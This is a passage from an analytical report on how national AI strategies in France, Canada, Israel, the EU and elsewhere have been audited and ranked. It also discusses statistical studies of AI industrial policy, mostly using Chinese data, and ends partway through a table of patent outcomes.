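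The Cour des comptes largely accepts this part of the account, but the strategy's grants explain little of the early growth. The largest scheme for generative AI offered €58 million for shared resources such as open models. It made its first commitments in June 2024 and had paid companies and laboratories only €9 million by June 2025. The dozen companies already existed by then. The coordinator's personal efforts may have mattered more, since he often met founders before they had set up a company or decided to do so in France. It is almost impossible to measure what those conversations achieved.

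The two accounts conflict on other points. In ActuIA, the coordinator puts the first phase at €1.85 billion, while the auditors could trace less than €1.3 billion in commitments. He calls the strategy's governance streamlined, but the auditors call it complex. He says the second phase focuses mainly on spreading AI through the economy, but he gives no figure for how many firms use it, and almost all his evidence concerns companies that make AI.

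Agreement between the auditors and the coordinator is not fully independent confirmation. The auditors' tables repeatedly cite him as a source, and some of the successes they report repeat his account in detail, such as France's success in all five EU competitions for AI testing facilities. Auditors often have no other source for such facts. The critical findings deserve more confidence than the favourable ones because they rest on payment records or go against the interests of the officials who supplied the information.

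The government also launched the third phase without thoroughly evaluating the earlier ones or looking closely at what other countries had done. The auditors' first recommendation was to put a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with authority over the other bodies, and to carry out the missing evaluation.

### Canada evaluates itself

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers the second phase of the Canadian strategy, worth C$443.8 million over ten years. The ministry runs the strategy, and its own audit and evaluation branch carried out the evaluation, as the law on public spending requires. The title page is dated January 2025, but the evaluation covers the period to 31 March 2025 and includes figures for the 2024–25 fiscal year, so the ministry must have finished it later.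 Canada evaluated the first phase only in 2022, a year after launching the second.

Unlike the French auditors, the Canadian evaluators started from a logic model. In the short term, the strategy should lead to more collaboration, more investment in AI products, and more support for research and training. These should make firms better at using AI, spread knowledge and produce more qualified people. Ultimately, the strategy should bring economic and social benefits from Canada's AI sector and preserve the country's international standing in AI research.

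The evaluators then compared results with targets, most of which the government had set for March 2026. The institutes in the table are the three in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto.

| Indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' engagements with firms and others | 450 | 907 in 2024–25 |
| Institutes' partner organizations | 800 | 713 |
| Active research partnerships | 250 | 357 in 2023–24 |
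| Research chairs | 135 | 129 in 2023–24 |
| Graduates supervised by chair holders | 160 | 310 in 2023–24 |
| Scientific publications | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
| Projects on AI's effects on society | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |

Some of these targets were too easy. The institutes already had 314 active partnerships in 2021–22, the first year of the phase, so they could have lost a fifth of them and still met the target of 250. They also passed the target of 150 research teams that year. Meeting such targets is weak evidence that the strategy improved anything.

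The later outcomes were weaker. Firms and other organizations that received grants through five industry groups, called innovation clusters, expected to create 562 jobs by 2025–26. From their survey answers, the evaluators estimated that they had created about 162 so far. Canada also missed one of its two targets for international rankings. In 2019 it had 10 percent of the world's top 0.5 percent of AI researchers, second to the United States. By 2022 its share had fallen to 3 percent and it ranked sixth. The number of AI researchers in Canada kept growing, but it grew faster in other countries.

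That fall is hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving Canada's standing. It is not a fair measure of the second phase, which had launched only about a year before the 2022 figure. It is better evidence about the first phase, which set out to attract and keep such people. But the share could have fallen even if the first phase worked, as larger countries put more money into research. Of the chair holders who answered the ministry's survey, 61 percent had considered a job abroad, so some of them might have left without the programme.

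Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also reports that only 4.7 percent of Canadian firms had adopted AI in 2024, which ranked the country 28th in the OECD. The figure appears in the chapter on why Canada needs the strategy, along with the lack of venture capital and skilled staff. By then the strategy had been running for seven years, and its second phase, which promised to promote the use of AI, had been running for three years. The evaluators could equally have treated the figure as a disappointing result. They could easily avoid doing so because the outcomes in the logic model concern firms that take part in the programmes, and the three institutes had only 713 partners.

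### Computing delays

The most critical finding concerns computers. The government had entrusted the strategy's C$40 million for computing to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a non-profit that serves universities. Of nine steps in the project, one was three months late and the other eight were one to two years late. The machines, for example, were selected 21 months late. In 2022–23 the alliance spent none of the roughly C$619,000 planned, and the following year it spent a little over half of the planned C$2.3 million.

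According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the purchase was delayed because equipment was scarce and too many parties were involved. The three institutes wanted the new processors quickly, while the alliance and the ministry wanted a fair national system for sharing them, and nobody had explained in advance how long approvals would take. The French state avoided most of these problems by enlarging a machine it already had. During the Canadian delay, large language models increased demand for computing, and in 2024 the government announced a further C$2 billion for it. Interviewees urged the government to learn from the first project before spending the new money.

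### Asking the people who got the money

Most of the positive findings come from people with a stake in the strategy. The ministry used five surveys, and all of them went to beneficiaries:

| Group | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of research chairs | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| Leaders of cluster projects | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Industry partners of the Montreal institute | 68 of 228 | 30% |
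| Industry partners of the Toronto institute | 34 of 112 | 30% |
| Industry partners of the Edmonton institute | 67 of 334 | 20% |

In total, 275 of 855 recipients replied, or about a third. Firms that gained little from working with an institute may well have been less likely to reply. The Toronto institute also ran the survey of its own partners. The 38 interviews do not balance this, because the evaluators spoke to ministry managers, leaders of the funded organizations, chair holders and members of the programme's committees. The evaluators also chose the four case studies in consultation with people involved in the strategy.

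The evaluators acknowledge that they had trouble separating the effect of the strategy from that of other federal AI programmes, so they asked the same circle of people about it. Of the 34 cluster project leaders, 38 percent (13 people) said they would not have gone ahead without the grant, and 22 percent said they would have used their own money. Among chair holders, 42 percent said their research would not have taken place. These answers are useful evidence about additionality, and they are believable partly because so many respondents admitted they would have done something anyway. But anyone who hopes for another grant has a reason to stress how much the last one mattered, and the sample of project leaders was small.

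The institutes' own data were more favorable than the survey results. In 2024–25, the Edmonton institute reported that all its industry partners had new or improved products, services or processes. The Montreal institute reported 67 percent and the Toronto institute 79 percent. In the survey, 53 percent of partners said they had developed at least one new AI solution.

Both governments awarded some of their money by competition, so evaluators could have compared winners with losers. Juries try to pick the strongest candidates, so the winners might have done better anyway. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers reduces this problem, but the French competition had only nine winners, too few for a statistical comparison. The Canadian clusters and institutes dealt with hundreds of firms, which would have made such a comparison more feasible.

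### Audits in Britain and the United States

Auditors in other countries have mostly examined narrower questions. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), by the UK's National Audit Office, covers one part of British policy. Of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey, 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70 percent were testing or planning uses. The office surveyed public bodies in general, not only those that had received money for AI, so its results provide a baseline for measuring later change, which the Canadian surveys do not.

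In the United States, the GAO checked in December 2023 whether federal agencies had carried out specific duties from laws and presidential orders on AI, including listing their uses of AI. Twenty of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 lists had gaps or errors. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Its task was simpler than the French auditors' because it could check agencies against defined duties. The audit could show whether an agency had listed its AI systems, but not whether those systems were safe.

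### Safety as an outcome

Neither the French nor the Canadian evaluation measured safety capacity as an outcome. In Canada, the part of the strategy closest to safety capacity was the standards programme, with about 2 percent of the budget. It was meant to help develop AI standards and set up a way to check whether organizations comply with them. The evaluators left it out on administrative grounds, because the Standards Council of Canada, which runs it, is a Crown corporation, a state-owned body that operates at arm's length from the ministries. The evaluation therefore does not show whether the standards money achieved anything.

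Safety comes up only in passing in the rest of the Canadian evaluation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports that stable funding allowed chair holders to move quickly into new subjects such as AI safety, but does not say how many did. Among the abilities that the institutes' industry partners said they had improved, ethics and governance came last, at 22 percent. The ministry's appendix on other federal AI programmes includes grants for logistics and regional development, but not the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched in November 2024.

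The most useful finding on the subject is that the strategy had no budget for international cooperation on responsible AI, although this work had become much more important since 2021. CIFAR, the research organization that manages the chairs, and other participants paid for it out of their own funds. One of the evaluation's three recommendations is that the ministry look for ways to support this work.

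The Cour des comptes describes France's progress on trustworthy AI as significant, based mainly on the EU competitions France had won and its membership of the international network of safety institutes. At the time, the state had not yet committed any of the money set aside for INESIA, the institute it was setting up to evaluate AI and its security. The priority that included INESIA had the same indicator as generative AI, the money that French startups raised. An increase in that funding would therefore have counted as progress on safety even if INESIA had not tested any models.

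The auditors name serious dangers, including cyberattacks and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But they urge the government to speed up the institute's creation as part of their advice on getting more firms to use AI, and the reason they give is that it would strengthen business confidence. They could have used the same methods to assess work on those dangers, by asking the institute's member organizations how many advanced models they had examined, when developers had given them access, and what happened after they found a fault. There might have been little to report in spring 2025, but the government would have had a baseline for measuring its third phase.

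## What joint audits and international rankings show

An audit of one country cannot show whether that country's problems are unusual. The French state paid out its AI money slowly and kept poor records of it, but other governments may do no better. In a joint audit, auditors ask several governments the same questions, while an international ranking scores dozens of countries on the same indicators. Both allow comparison but provide much less detail about each country.

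### Twelve countries and one questionnaire

In March 2026, twelve supreme audit institutions reported on how well their governments had prepared for AI. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the association of European audit institutions, covers Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's State Comptroller led the project, which ran from planning in May 2024 to the final report in December 2025. The participants chose nine subjects by vote, including strategy, budgets, infrastructure, staff and language technology, and turned them into more than 92 questions.

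Each institution examined its own country, but in varying depth. Lithuania's auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and then collected information from the 22 that were running AI projects. Latvia's auditors relied mainly on one ministry, public documents and a survey, and deliberately drew no conclusions. Israel's auditors finished their examination in March 2024, before the joint project began, whereas French auditors were still hearing from officials in September 2025.

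The table gives the findings most relevant to delivery. The percentages have different bases because some institutions could not get an answer to every question. EUROSAI reports percentages and numbers of answers, and the numbers of countries are calculated from these. The base for the evaluation row is unclear, but 44 percent is consistent with four out of nine.

| Finding | Share | Countries |
|---|---|---|
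| Has a defined budget for AI | 45% | 5 of 11 |
| Lack of skilled people holds back AI in the public sector | 92% | 11 of 12 |
| Industry is short of AI experts | 100% | 9 of 9 |
| Universities are short of AI researchers | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Has a way to evaluate its AI projects | 44% | probably 4 of 9 |
| AI has raised productivity in the public sector | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Developers must check public-sector AI for bias before use | 22% | 2 of 9 |

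The budget finding is one of the stronger ones, because a government has little to gain from telling auditors that it does not know what it spends. The six countries without a defined budget spread their AI spending across digital programmes, innovation funds and ordinary ministry budgets. In Latvia, the auditors found no common way of recording AI spending and considered it impossible to separate that spending from other investments.

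Only five countries gave any breakdown of their budgets. Infrastructure, especially computing capacity, often took the largest share. One country put 49 percent into high-performance computing, and another classified 83 percent as indirect support for AI, linked to such computers. Regulation and governance were among the smaller items where governments listed them at all. Five countries are too few to establish a European pattern, especially since each government used its own categories. A supercomputer may also serve weather forecasters and physicists, in which case counting its full cost as AI spending overstates the investment in AI infrastructure. Spending on regulation may be understated, because an existing authority that starts to check AI systems may pay for this from its general budget.

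All nine countries that answered reported a shortage of experts, so the shortage cannot explain why some of them delivered more than others. EUROSAI does not say how many posts were empty or what kind of expert was missing. The shortage is plausible, but ministries also have a reason to report one, since it helps them justify requests for money and excuse delays.

Seven governments reported that AI had made the public sector more productive, but only about four had any way to evaluate their AI projects. If the same countries answered both questions, some governments reported gains that they had no established way to measure.

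The answers are good evidence that certain problems exist in several countries with different administrations, but poor evidence of how common those problems are in Europe, because the twelve institutions volunteered and Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom are missing. The numbers are also small. One country changes the result by nine percentage points when there are eleven answers, and by twenty when there are five.

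None of the nine subjects was the safety of advanced AI. The question on bias comes closest to testing, but it concerns systems that public bodies use themselves. Lithuania's national report found that 18 of the 22 public bodies running AI projects did not identify or assess risks, and none carried out an impact assessment or had a plan to reduce the risks. The bodies told the auditors that the risks mattered but that they had no method for managing them.

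### What Israel did with its budget

The national reports in the appendix are often more useful than the joint percentages. Israel's State Comptroller compared the money that the government had approved for the first phase of its AI programme, from 2021 to 2023, with the agreements that public bodies had signed by the end:

| Area | Approved (million shekels) | Signed (million shekels) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
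| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Skilled people | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole phase | about 550 | 220 | 40% |

The auditors call this money "realized", but a signed agreement only commits money, and tens of millions of shekels had not yet been delivered. The figure for language processing depends heavily on a 37-million-shekel contract that the defence research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Without that contract, the share would be 56 percent.

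Hungary and France did best when they bought computers, whereas Israel did worst. France enlarged an existing machine, but Israel had to create new infrastructure through several bodies, and its defence research directorate did not meet its obligations to the other partners. Buying a computer therefore seems easy only when somebody already owns a suitable site and knows how to run the machine.

The approved budget was far below what experts had recommended. In 2020, one group proposed a programme worth 10 billion shekels and a committee proposed about half as much. The government approved roughly 1 billion in two phases and never adopted an overall plan. It decided on the second phase in February 2023, but the partners did not sign their agreement until September 2024. The auditors expected the partners to use about 10 percent of the money in the first two of the four years.

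North Macedonia's auditors found a different kind of failure, which a count of projects or launches would not have revealed. Between 2018 and 2023, a public innovation fund helped finance 48 projects that included some AI, worth €6.1 million, but the public sector used none of them. The government also spent €150,000 on a digital assistant for investors, which went out of service partly because nobody renewed its maintenance contract.

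### The EU's investment targets

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined how the European Commission had carried out its AI plans of 2018 and 2021. The auditors reviewed Commission documents, interviewed officials and surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, of which 20 replied. They also examined ten finished research projects in detail and visited the organizations behind four of them. They estimated EU spending on AI by searching grant titles for terms such as "machine learning", so the totals could miss projects with less obvious titles.

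The plans contained targets for investment but none for results:

| Money | Period | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public and private AI investment in the EU | 2018–2020 | €20 billion | Exceeded |
| AI grants from EU programmes | 2018–2020 | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion |
| AI grants from EU programmes | 2021–2022 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 billion |

The €0.6 billion shortfall arose mostly because the EU did not adopt its new research programme, Horizon Europe, until April 2021. The €20 billion target, which the EU exceeded, is more of a problem. The 2018 plan was supposed to make the EU the world's leading region for advanced, ethical and secure AI, but the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The Commission had not documented why it chose €20 billion or specified how to measure it. It also did not raise the target when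 investment elsewhere grew rapidly, so the EU could meet it and still fall further behind.

The Commission also did not know how much each country was supposed to contribute. Only nine of the 20 authorities that replied had set multi-year spending targets. The Commission had asked all member states to publish national strategies by June 2019, and the auditors counted ten that did. They included Lithuania, whose own auditors say the government never adopted the strategy it drafted that year.

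Monitoring was weakest after the money had been paid out. The Commission had promised annual reviews of its plans but produced one internal report, in 2022, which covered only some of its own actions. Twenty of the 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022 were late. A research centre within the Commission compared national strategies until 2022, when the Commission ended the work. The Commission had no performance targets for AI grants, and it collected no information on what happened to projects from the research programme that ended in 2020 once they had finished.

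By the end of 2022, an EU scheme to invest in companies working on AI or blockchain had paid out about €394 million, including money from private funds. Slightly more than half of the EU's money went to companies outside the EU. The European Court of Auditors picked 20 of the 155 companies at random and looked at their websites. Only six showed substantial evidence of innovation in either technology, and two no longer existed. Websites are weak evidence, but the Commission had nothing better because fund managers did not have to describe a company's AI activities when they applied.

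The auditors addressed safety mainly as part of trustworthy AI. The Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, but they were not binding on the member states or on the Commission's own funding, and no mechanism ensured that anyone applied them consistently. The auditors concluded that nobody could be sure whether the 2018 plan had promoted trustworthy AI. Of the four research networks that the EU financed under Horizon Europe, the one for secure and safe AI received the smallest grant, €7.4 million.

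The EU's 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion for "testing and experimentation facilities", of which the Commission had committed €111 million at the time of the audit. It launched four, for farming and food, health, manufacturing and smart cities, where companies can try out their products under realistic conditions. The facilities do not add to the narrow count of safety capacity because their purpose was to help European firms bring AI to market, although a hospital may well be safer if a company has tested its software in one first.

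The auditors recommended that the Commission agree on national investment targets by the end of 2024, and that by the end of 2025 it label AI spending throughout the EU budget and set measurable targets for it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, responded to the report in *European Court of Auditors Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), a set of conclusions dated 5 November 2024. It agreed that measurable targets and indicators were necessary, but did not want them to create extra burdens for grant recipients, member states or the bodies that run the programmes.

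The concern about burdens is reasonable. One project in the auditors' sample developed cybersecurity for self-driving cars. Its plan for using the results grew from about eight pages to 117, but the project led to no product, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone continued the work. Asking the researchers a short question two years later would have been less work for everyone and told the Commission more.

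### How the rankings are built

Governments often cite international rankings as evidence that their strategies work, and some have set official ranking targets. Canada met one of its two targets and missed the other. Whether such a result means anything depends on what the index measures.

The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, is among the best-known international rankings. Its 2024 edition ranks 83 countries in seven categories, none of them devoted to safety: talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial activity. It also ranks them by scale, which favours large countries, and by intensity, which adjusts for a country's size. India ranks fourth for scale but 36th for intensity, while Singapore ranks 11th for scale and first for intensity.

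The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks governments by their readiness to use AI in public services. In its 2024 index, a country's total is the average of three scores, for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government score has four equally weighted parts, so each makes up a twelfth of the total. One covers governance and ethics, including data protection law, cybersecurity and ethical principles. Another depends only on whether the country has a national AI strategy.

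Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool instead lets users choose the weights. The 2024 version covers 36 countries and has 42 indicators in eight groups, one of which is responsible AI. That group relies largely on counts of research papers, so it measures academic interest in the subject more than a state's ability to test AI systems. Users can give the group all the weight or none, so a claim about a country's rank is incomplete without the weights used.

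The Global Index on Responsible AI, which first appeared in 2024, is the only one of these rankings that deals mainly with protecting people. Researchers in 138 countries looked for government rules, government actions and the work of other organizations on 19 themes, such as children's rights, labour protection and access to remedies. One of the 19 themes covers the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems. Even on that theme, a government can score well by issuing rules without employing anyone who could examine a frontier model.

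Building an excellent laboratory for testing frontier models would therefore hardly change a government's position in these four rankings. The government could gain more in the Oxford index by publishing a strategy.

### What a change of rank can show

EUROSAI reprints the 2024 tables of the Global AI Index and the Oxford index. The places in the Oxford column below follow from the scores:

| Country | Global AI Index, overall | Global AI Index, government strategy | Oxford index |
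|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| France | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Israel | 9 | 32 | 17 |
| Switzerland | 12 | 64 | 30 |
| Saudi Arabia | 14 | 1 | 22 |

China ranks second in the world in an index of countries' overall strength in AI, but 23rd in an index of governments' readiness to use it. Saudi Arabia ranks first for government strategy in the Global AI Index but 60th for talent. Switzerland ranks twelfth overall, although its strategy ranks 64th. A good score for strategy and a strong AI sector often go together, but these two countries show that neither guarantees the other.

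Switzerland's case also shows how much a ranking can depend on the definition of a national strategy. EUROSAI lists it among the countries with an approved AI strategy, although the document covers only the federal administration. Switzerland's government score in the Oxford index is unusually low for a rich, well-run country, which suggests that Oxford Insights did not count the document. If so, publishing a national strategy would have added 8.3 points to Switzerland's total and moved it from 30th to seventh place, even if officials had not yet carried out any of the strategy's measures.

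Small differences in score can also produce large jumps in rank. In the Oxford index, less than two points out of 100 separate Finland in ninth place from Israel in 17th. A country in that group could move several places because a source updated its data or because a country ranked near it scored slightly better.

France rose from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index between 2023 and 2024. The main grant schemes in the second phase of its strategy can hardly have caused the rise, because the state had barely begun to commit money to them when the 2024 edition came out in September of that year. The sudden growth of French companies such as Mistral is a more likely explanation. Research funding from the first phase may have helped make that growth possible, and the larger supercomputer may also have helped, but a ranking can't show how much either contributed.

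Israel's State Comptroller reported that the country had fallen from fifth to ninth place in the Global AI Index between 2019 and 2024, and from 20th to 30th in the Oxford index between 2020 and 2023. The auditors attributed the decline partly to the government's failure to adopt and carry out a national programme. The growth of the Global AI Index from 62 to 83 countries probably does not explain Israel's fall in that ranking, because the eight countries ahead of it are all established AI powers that any earlier edition would have included.

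The Oxford index is harder to reconcile with the auditors' explanation. In the 2024 edition, Israel rose from 30th to 17th, above its starting position, and its rank on the government score rose from about 68th to 24th. Yet in November 2024 the auditors still found no approved and funded national programme. A new answer to the question about a national strategy could account for most of such a jump, but this can't be confirmed because the published table contains only the three main scores. The auditors' budget figures give little support for treating the rise as proof of good policy, which is a reason not to treat the earlier fall as proof of bad policy.

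EUROSAI also looked for correlations between several rankings in the twelve countries. It concluded that human capital was the foundation of a country's AI capacity, and that countries investing heavily in infrastructure without comparable progress in business or research saw little effect. Both claims may be true, but talent is one of the seven categories of the Global AI Index, so countries with more skilled people rank higher partly because of how the index is built. Twelve countries are also too few to separate the effect of skills from that of wealth, since rich countries tend to have more of everything these indices measure.

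The individual categories are more useful than the overall rank because they can show an evaluator where to look for problems. In 2024 Israel ranked seventh for talent and research but 26th for infrastructure, which fits the auditors' finding that it had committed only 11 percent of its computing budget. An evaluator would still need the budget records to find the cause, because a country can also rank low for infrastructure when its government spends its full budget on time but other countries spend more.

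## What statistical studies say about the effects of AI industrial policy

Economists try to estimate how much of a country's progress in AI its government caused by comparing firms, cities or inventors that received support with others that did not. Audits and rankings do not show this. Most of the economic research on AI policy uses Chinese data. The research provides fairly good evidence about the effects of access to government data, much weaker evidence about pilot cities and national strategies, and none about safety.

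### Why growth after a policy proves little

Investment in AI has risen almost everywhere since 2017, so nearly any government can point to growth after it published its plan. *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, studied AI inventors in 42 countries. It found that their output rose after governments introduced AI policies, but more slowly than the output of inventors in countries without such policies over the same years. Comparing output only before and after the policies would have made them look successful.

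The method behind this comparison is called difference-in-differences. An analyst measures an outcome before and after the policy in both groups, then subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the supported group:

effect = (supported after − supported before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, a group of supported cities goes from 100 to 160 AI patents a year, while a similar group without support goes from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of support is (160 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 30 patents a year, half the 60 that a before-and-after comparison would give.

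This is correct only if the supported cities would also have gained 30 patents without the programme. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If strong universities would have brought the supported cities to 150 anyway, the programme added only 10. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts check whether the two groups grew at the same pace before the policy. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have affected one of the groups at the same time as the policy.

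The method also assumes that the programme does not affect the comparison cities. Suppose both groups would have reached 140 patents without the programme, but it drew inventors from the comparison cities to the supported ones, so that the supported cities reached 160 and the comparison cities only 130. The estimate would still be 30, but the country would have gained only 10 patents, because the supported cities gained 20 and the others lost 10.

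With many cities and years, researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome in city i and year t, αᵢ captures permanent differences between cities, and λₜ captures changes shared by all cities in year t. Dᵢₜ equals 1 once a city has the policy and 0 before that, εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder, and β is the estimated effect. In a study of cities within one country, λₜ also absorbs any effect the national strategy had on all cities alike, so β can't show whether the strategy as a whole worked.

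When no single country or city makes a good comparison, an analyst can use the synthetic control method to build one from a weighted average of several unsupported places. For a country with a 2017 strategy, the best match might be 60 percent of one country and 40 percent of another. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average resembles the supported place before the policy, then uses the average's later path to estimate what would have happened without the policy. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) uses a version of this method to compare AI conferences with other computer science conferences, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses it to compare petitions from countries with and without access to an AI writing tool.

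Both methods need countries without the policy for comparison, and these are becoming scarce. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reports that 49 countries had published strategies by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022. Those that waited also differ from the early adopters. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. A weighted average of countries with little AI research will not closely resemble Canada or France in 2016.

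### The wider economics of industrial policy

Earlier studies of industrial policy mostly reported correlations, which are hard to interpret because governments may support industries that are already growing or ones that are struggling. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews newer studies that measure policies more carefully and do more to separate causation from correlation. These studies generally reach more favourable conclusions, but the effects depend on context, so the review gives more reason to take industrial policy seriously than to support any particular AI programme.

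The usual argument for public support is that a firm pays for its research while others benefit from the results too. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that research returns about 60 percent to society but only 15 percent to the firm that pays for it. Investors also tend to avoid risky projects that take many years and offer no collateral.

Critics reply that officials may choose the wrong firms, or that firms and officials may use a programme for their own benefit. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* notes that opponents of state investment in American AI companies cite corruption and waste in China's semiconductor funds. A programme may also pay for research that would have happened anyway, and governments find it hard to avoid all these problems at once. A tax credit open to every firm doesn't require officials to pick winners, but it pays for much routine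 research of this kind. A grant for unusually risky projects can avoid that, but only if officials choose well.

Difference-in-differences deals with some of these objections better than others. If subsidized firms would have grown anyway, similar firms without a subsidy should grow too, and the estimate will be close to zero. But if well-connected firms get other favours along with the subsidy, the estimate may also include the effects of those favours.

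### Police data and commercial software

The most convincing estimate for AI comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022). They asked whether Chinese firms that supply facial recognition to the police go on to develop more products for private customers. A firm that trains an algorithm on street-camera video may be able to reuse it in software that recognizes shoppers, but work for the police could also take engineers away from commercial projects.

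The researchers identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and linked them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. They labelled 13,000 software products by hand, then used a neural network to sort the software by intended customer. The network's median accuracy was 72 percent, so they counted a product as commercial only if its description clearly indicated a commercial use.

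To separate the effect of the data from that of the money, reputation and political connections that come with police contracts, the researchers concentrated on firms whose first contract came from a public security agency. They classed a contract as data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per inhabitant than the median, and as data-poor otherwise. They then compared how the firms' output changed after the contract. They call the design "triple differences" because it compares output over time, between firms with and without contracts, and between contracts that provide more and less data.

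Three years after a data-rich contract, firms had released about 1.9 more commercial products (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) than they would have after a data-poor one, an increase of 20 percent over their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government, so the police work does not seem to have displaced commercial development.

On average, the firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released 27 products, compared with 21 for the others. The method removes such permanent differences, and the two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a firm's home province, where political ties might matter most. Another of their checks, which compares police contracts with contracts from bodies such as schools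 and banks, is weaker. They argue that the selection of firms often ran in the opposite direction for the non-police contracts, but their example, the firms' capital, contradicts their own summary table. An agency might also have picked a firm because it could tell the firm was about to grow, which earlier trends would not reveal.

The study is good evidence that access to state data increased the number of commercial products, but not that China's 2017 plan worked, because the method removes the effect of anything that changed for all firms at once. The number of products is also a poor measure of profits, and it doesn't measure how surveillance harmed the people in the videos. Beraja and colleagues say that a full evaluation would have to include the harm to privacy and civil liberties.

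### The Chinese state as an investor

Chinese governments also buy stakes in AI companies through their own venture capital funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the investments of 1,863 such funds. More than 80 percent of the transactions went through other funds, so the study followed the money through up to four layers of ownership. It found that government funds put US$184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

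Private funds picked firms that had already produced about three times as much software as the firms government funds picked. Yet the output of government-backed firms grew by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than that of privately backed firms. This counts against the view that officials just wasted the money on firms with no prospects. But percentage growth favours firms that start small. A hypothetical firm that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. By 2023, the privately backed firms had still produced more software in total.

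Among firms that received both government and private investment, about 71 percent got the government's first. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the government's money came through another fund. Government funds may therefore help private investors discover promising firms, especially in poorer provinces, where private funds are rare. But private investors may instead value the political protection a government shareholder brings, or government funds may just invest earlier.

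Beraja and colleagues present these findings as descriptive rather than causal, since they don't know how the same firms would have done without the money. They also define AI firms broadly, counting about 1.4 million by searching business registrations for keywords including "big data" and "automation". They conclude that it is still unclear whether the innovation was worth the investment.

### Pilot cities

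China's science ministry began creating AI pilot zones in 2019, offering selected cities benefits such as financial support and favourable local rules. Researchers have compared these cities with other Chinese cities in many difference-in-differences studies. *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026), for example, uses data on 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and finds that the zones raised an index of urban resilience by 0.038.

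The ministry chose cities where AI was already well established because it wanted to expand the industry there, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by CSET, an American research centre. The ministry cited Beijing's research institutes and Shenzhen's concentration of talent. Such cities might well have pulled ahead of the others without the zones.

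*Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* addresses this problem by using only provinces with at least one pilot city. The estimated effect on entrepreneurship remains positive. However, Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are province-level cities, so they have no comparison city in the same province. In other provinces, the comparison cities are closer to the pilot cities and may be more likely to lose talent to them. Adding control variables also raises the estimate from 0.142 to 0.465, so the result depends heavily on which controls the model includes.

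The range of outcomes studied is another reason for caution. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* finds that the zones made share-price crashes less likely. Other researchers have used a separate pilot programme, run by the industry ministry. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* examines innovation in cities, and *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* examines companies' environmental and social record. If many teams test many outcomes on the same few cities, some will find an effect by chance, and journals may be more likely to publish those results. Both programmes also began in 2019, shortly before the pandemic, which may have affected cities with strong digital industries differently from others.

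*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examined experiments since 1980 and found that most took place in favourable locations. A working-paper version puts the share at more than 80 percent, judged by local economic development. Local politicians also made efforts during the experiments that they did not continue when the policies went nationwide. Even an accurate estimate of a policy's effect in the pilot cities would therefore probably exaggerate what the same policy could do elsewhere.

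### Comparing whole countries

The study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of national AI policies. They collected about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 and used ChatGPT to identify national, AI-specific policies in the OECD's database. They compared each inventor's output before and after the inventor's country adopted its first such policy, using inventors in countries that had none yet as the control group.

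| Outcome for an inventor | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Share of AI patents that are novel | +2.8 percentage points |
| Number of novel AI patents | +3.4% |
| Number of AI patents | −9% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% |
| Number of patents, weighted by citations | −37.5% |

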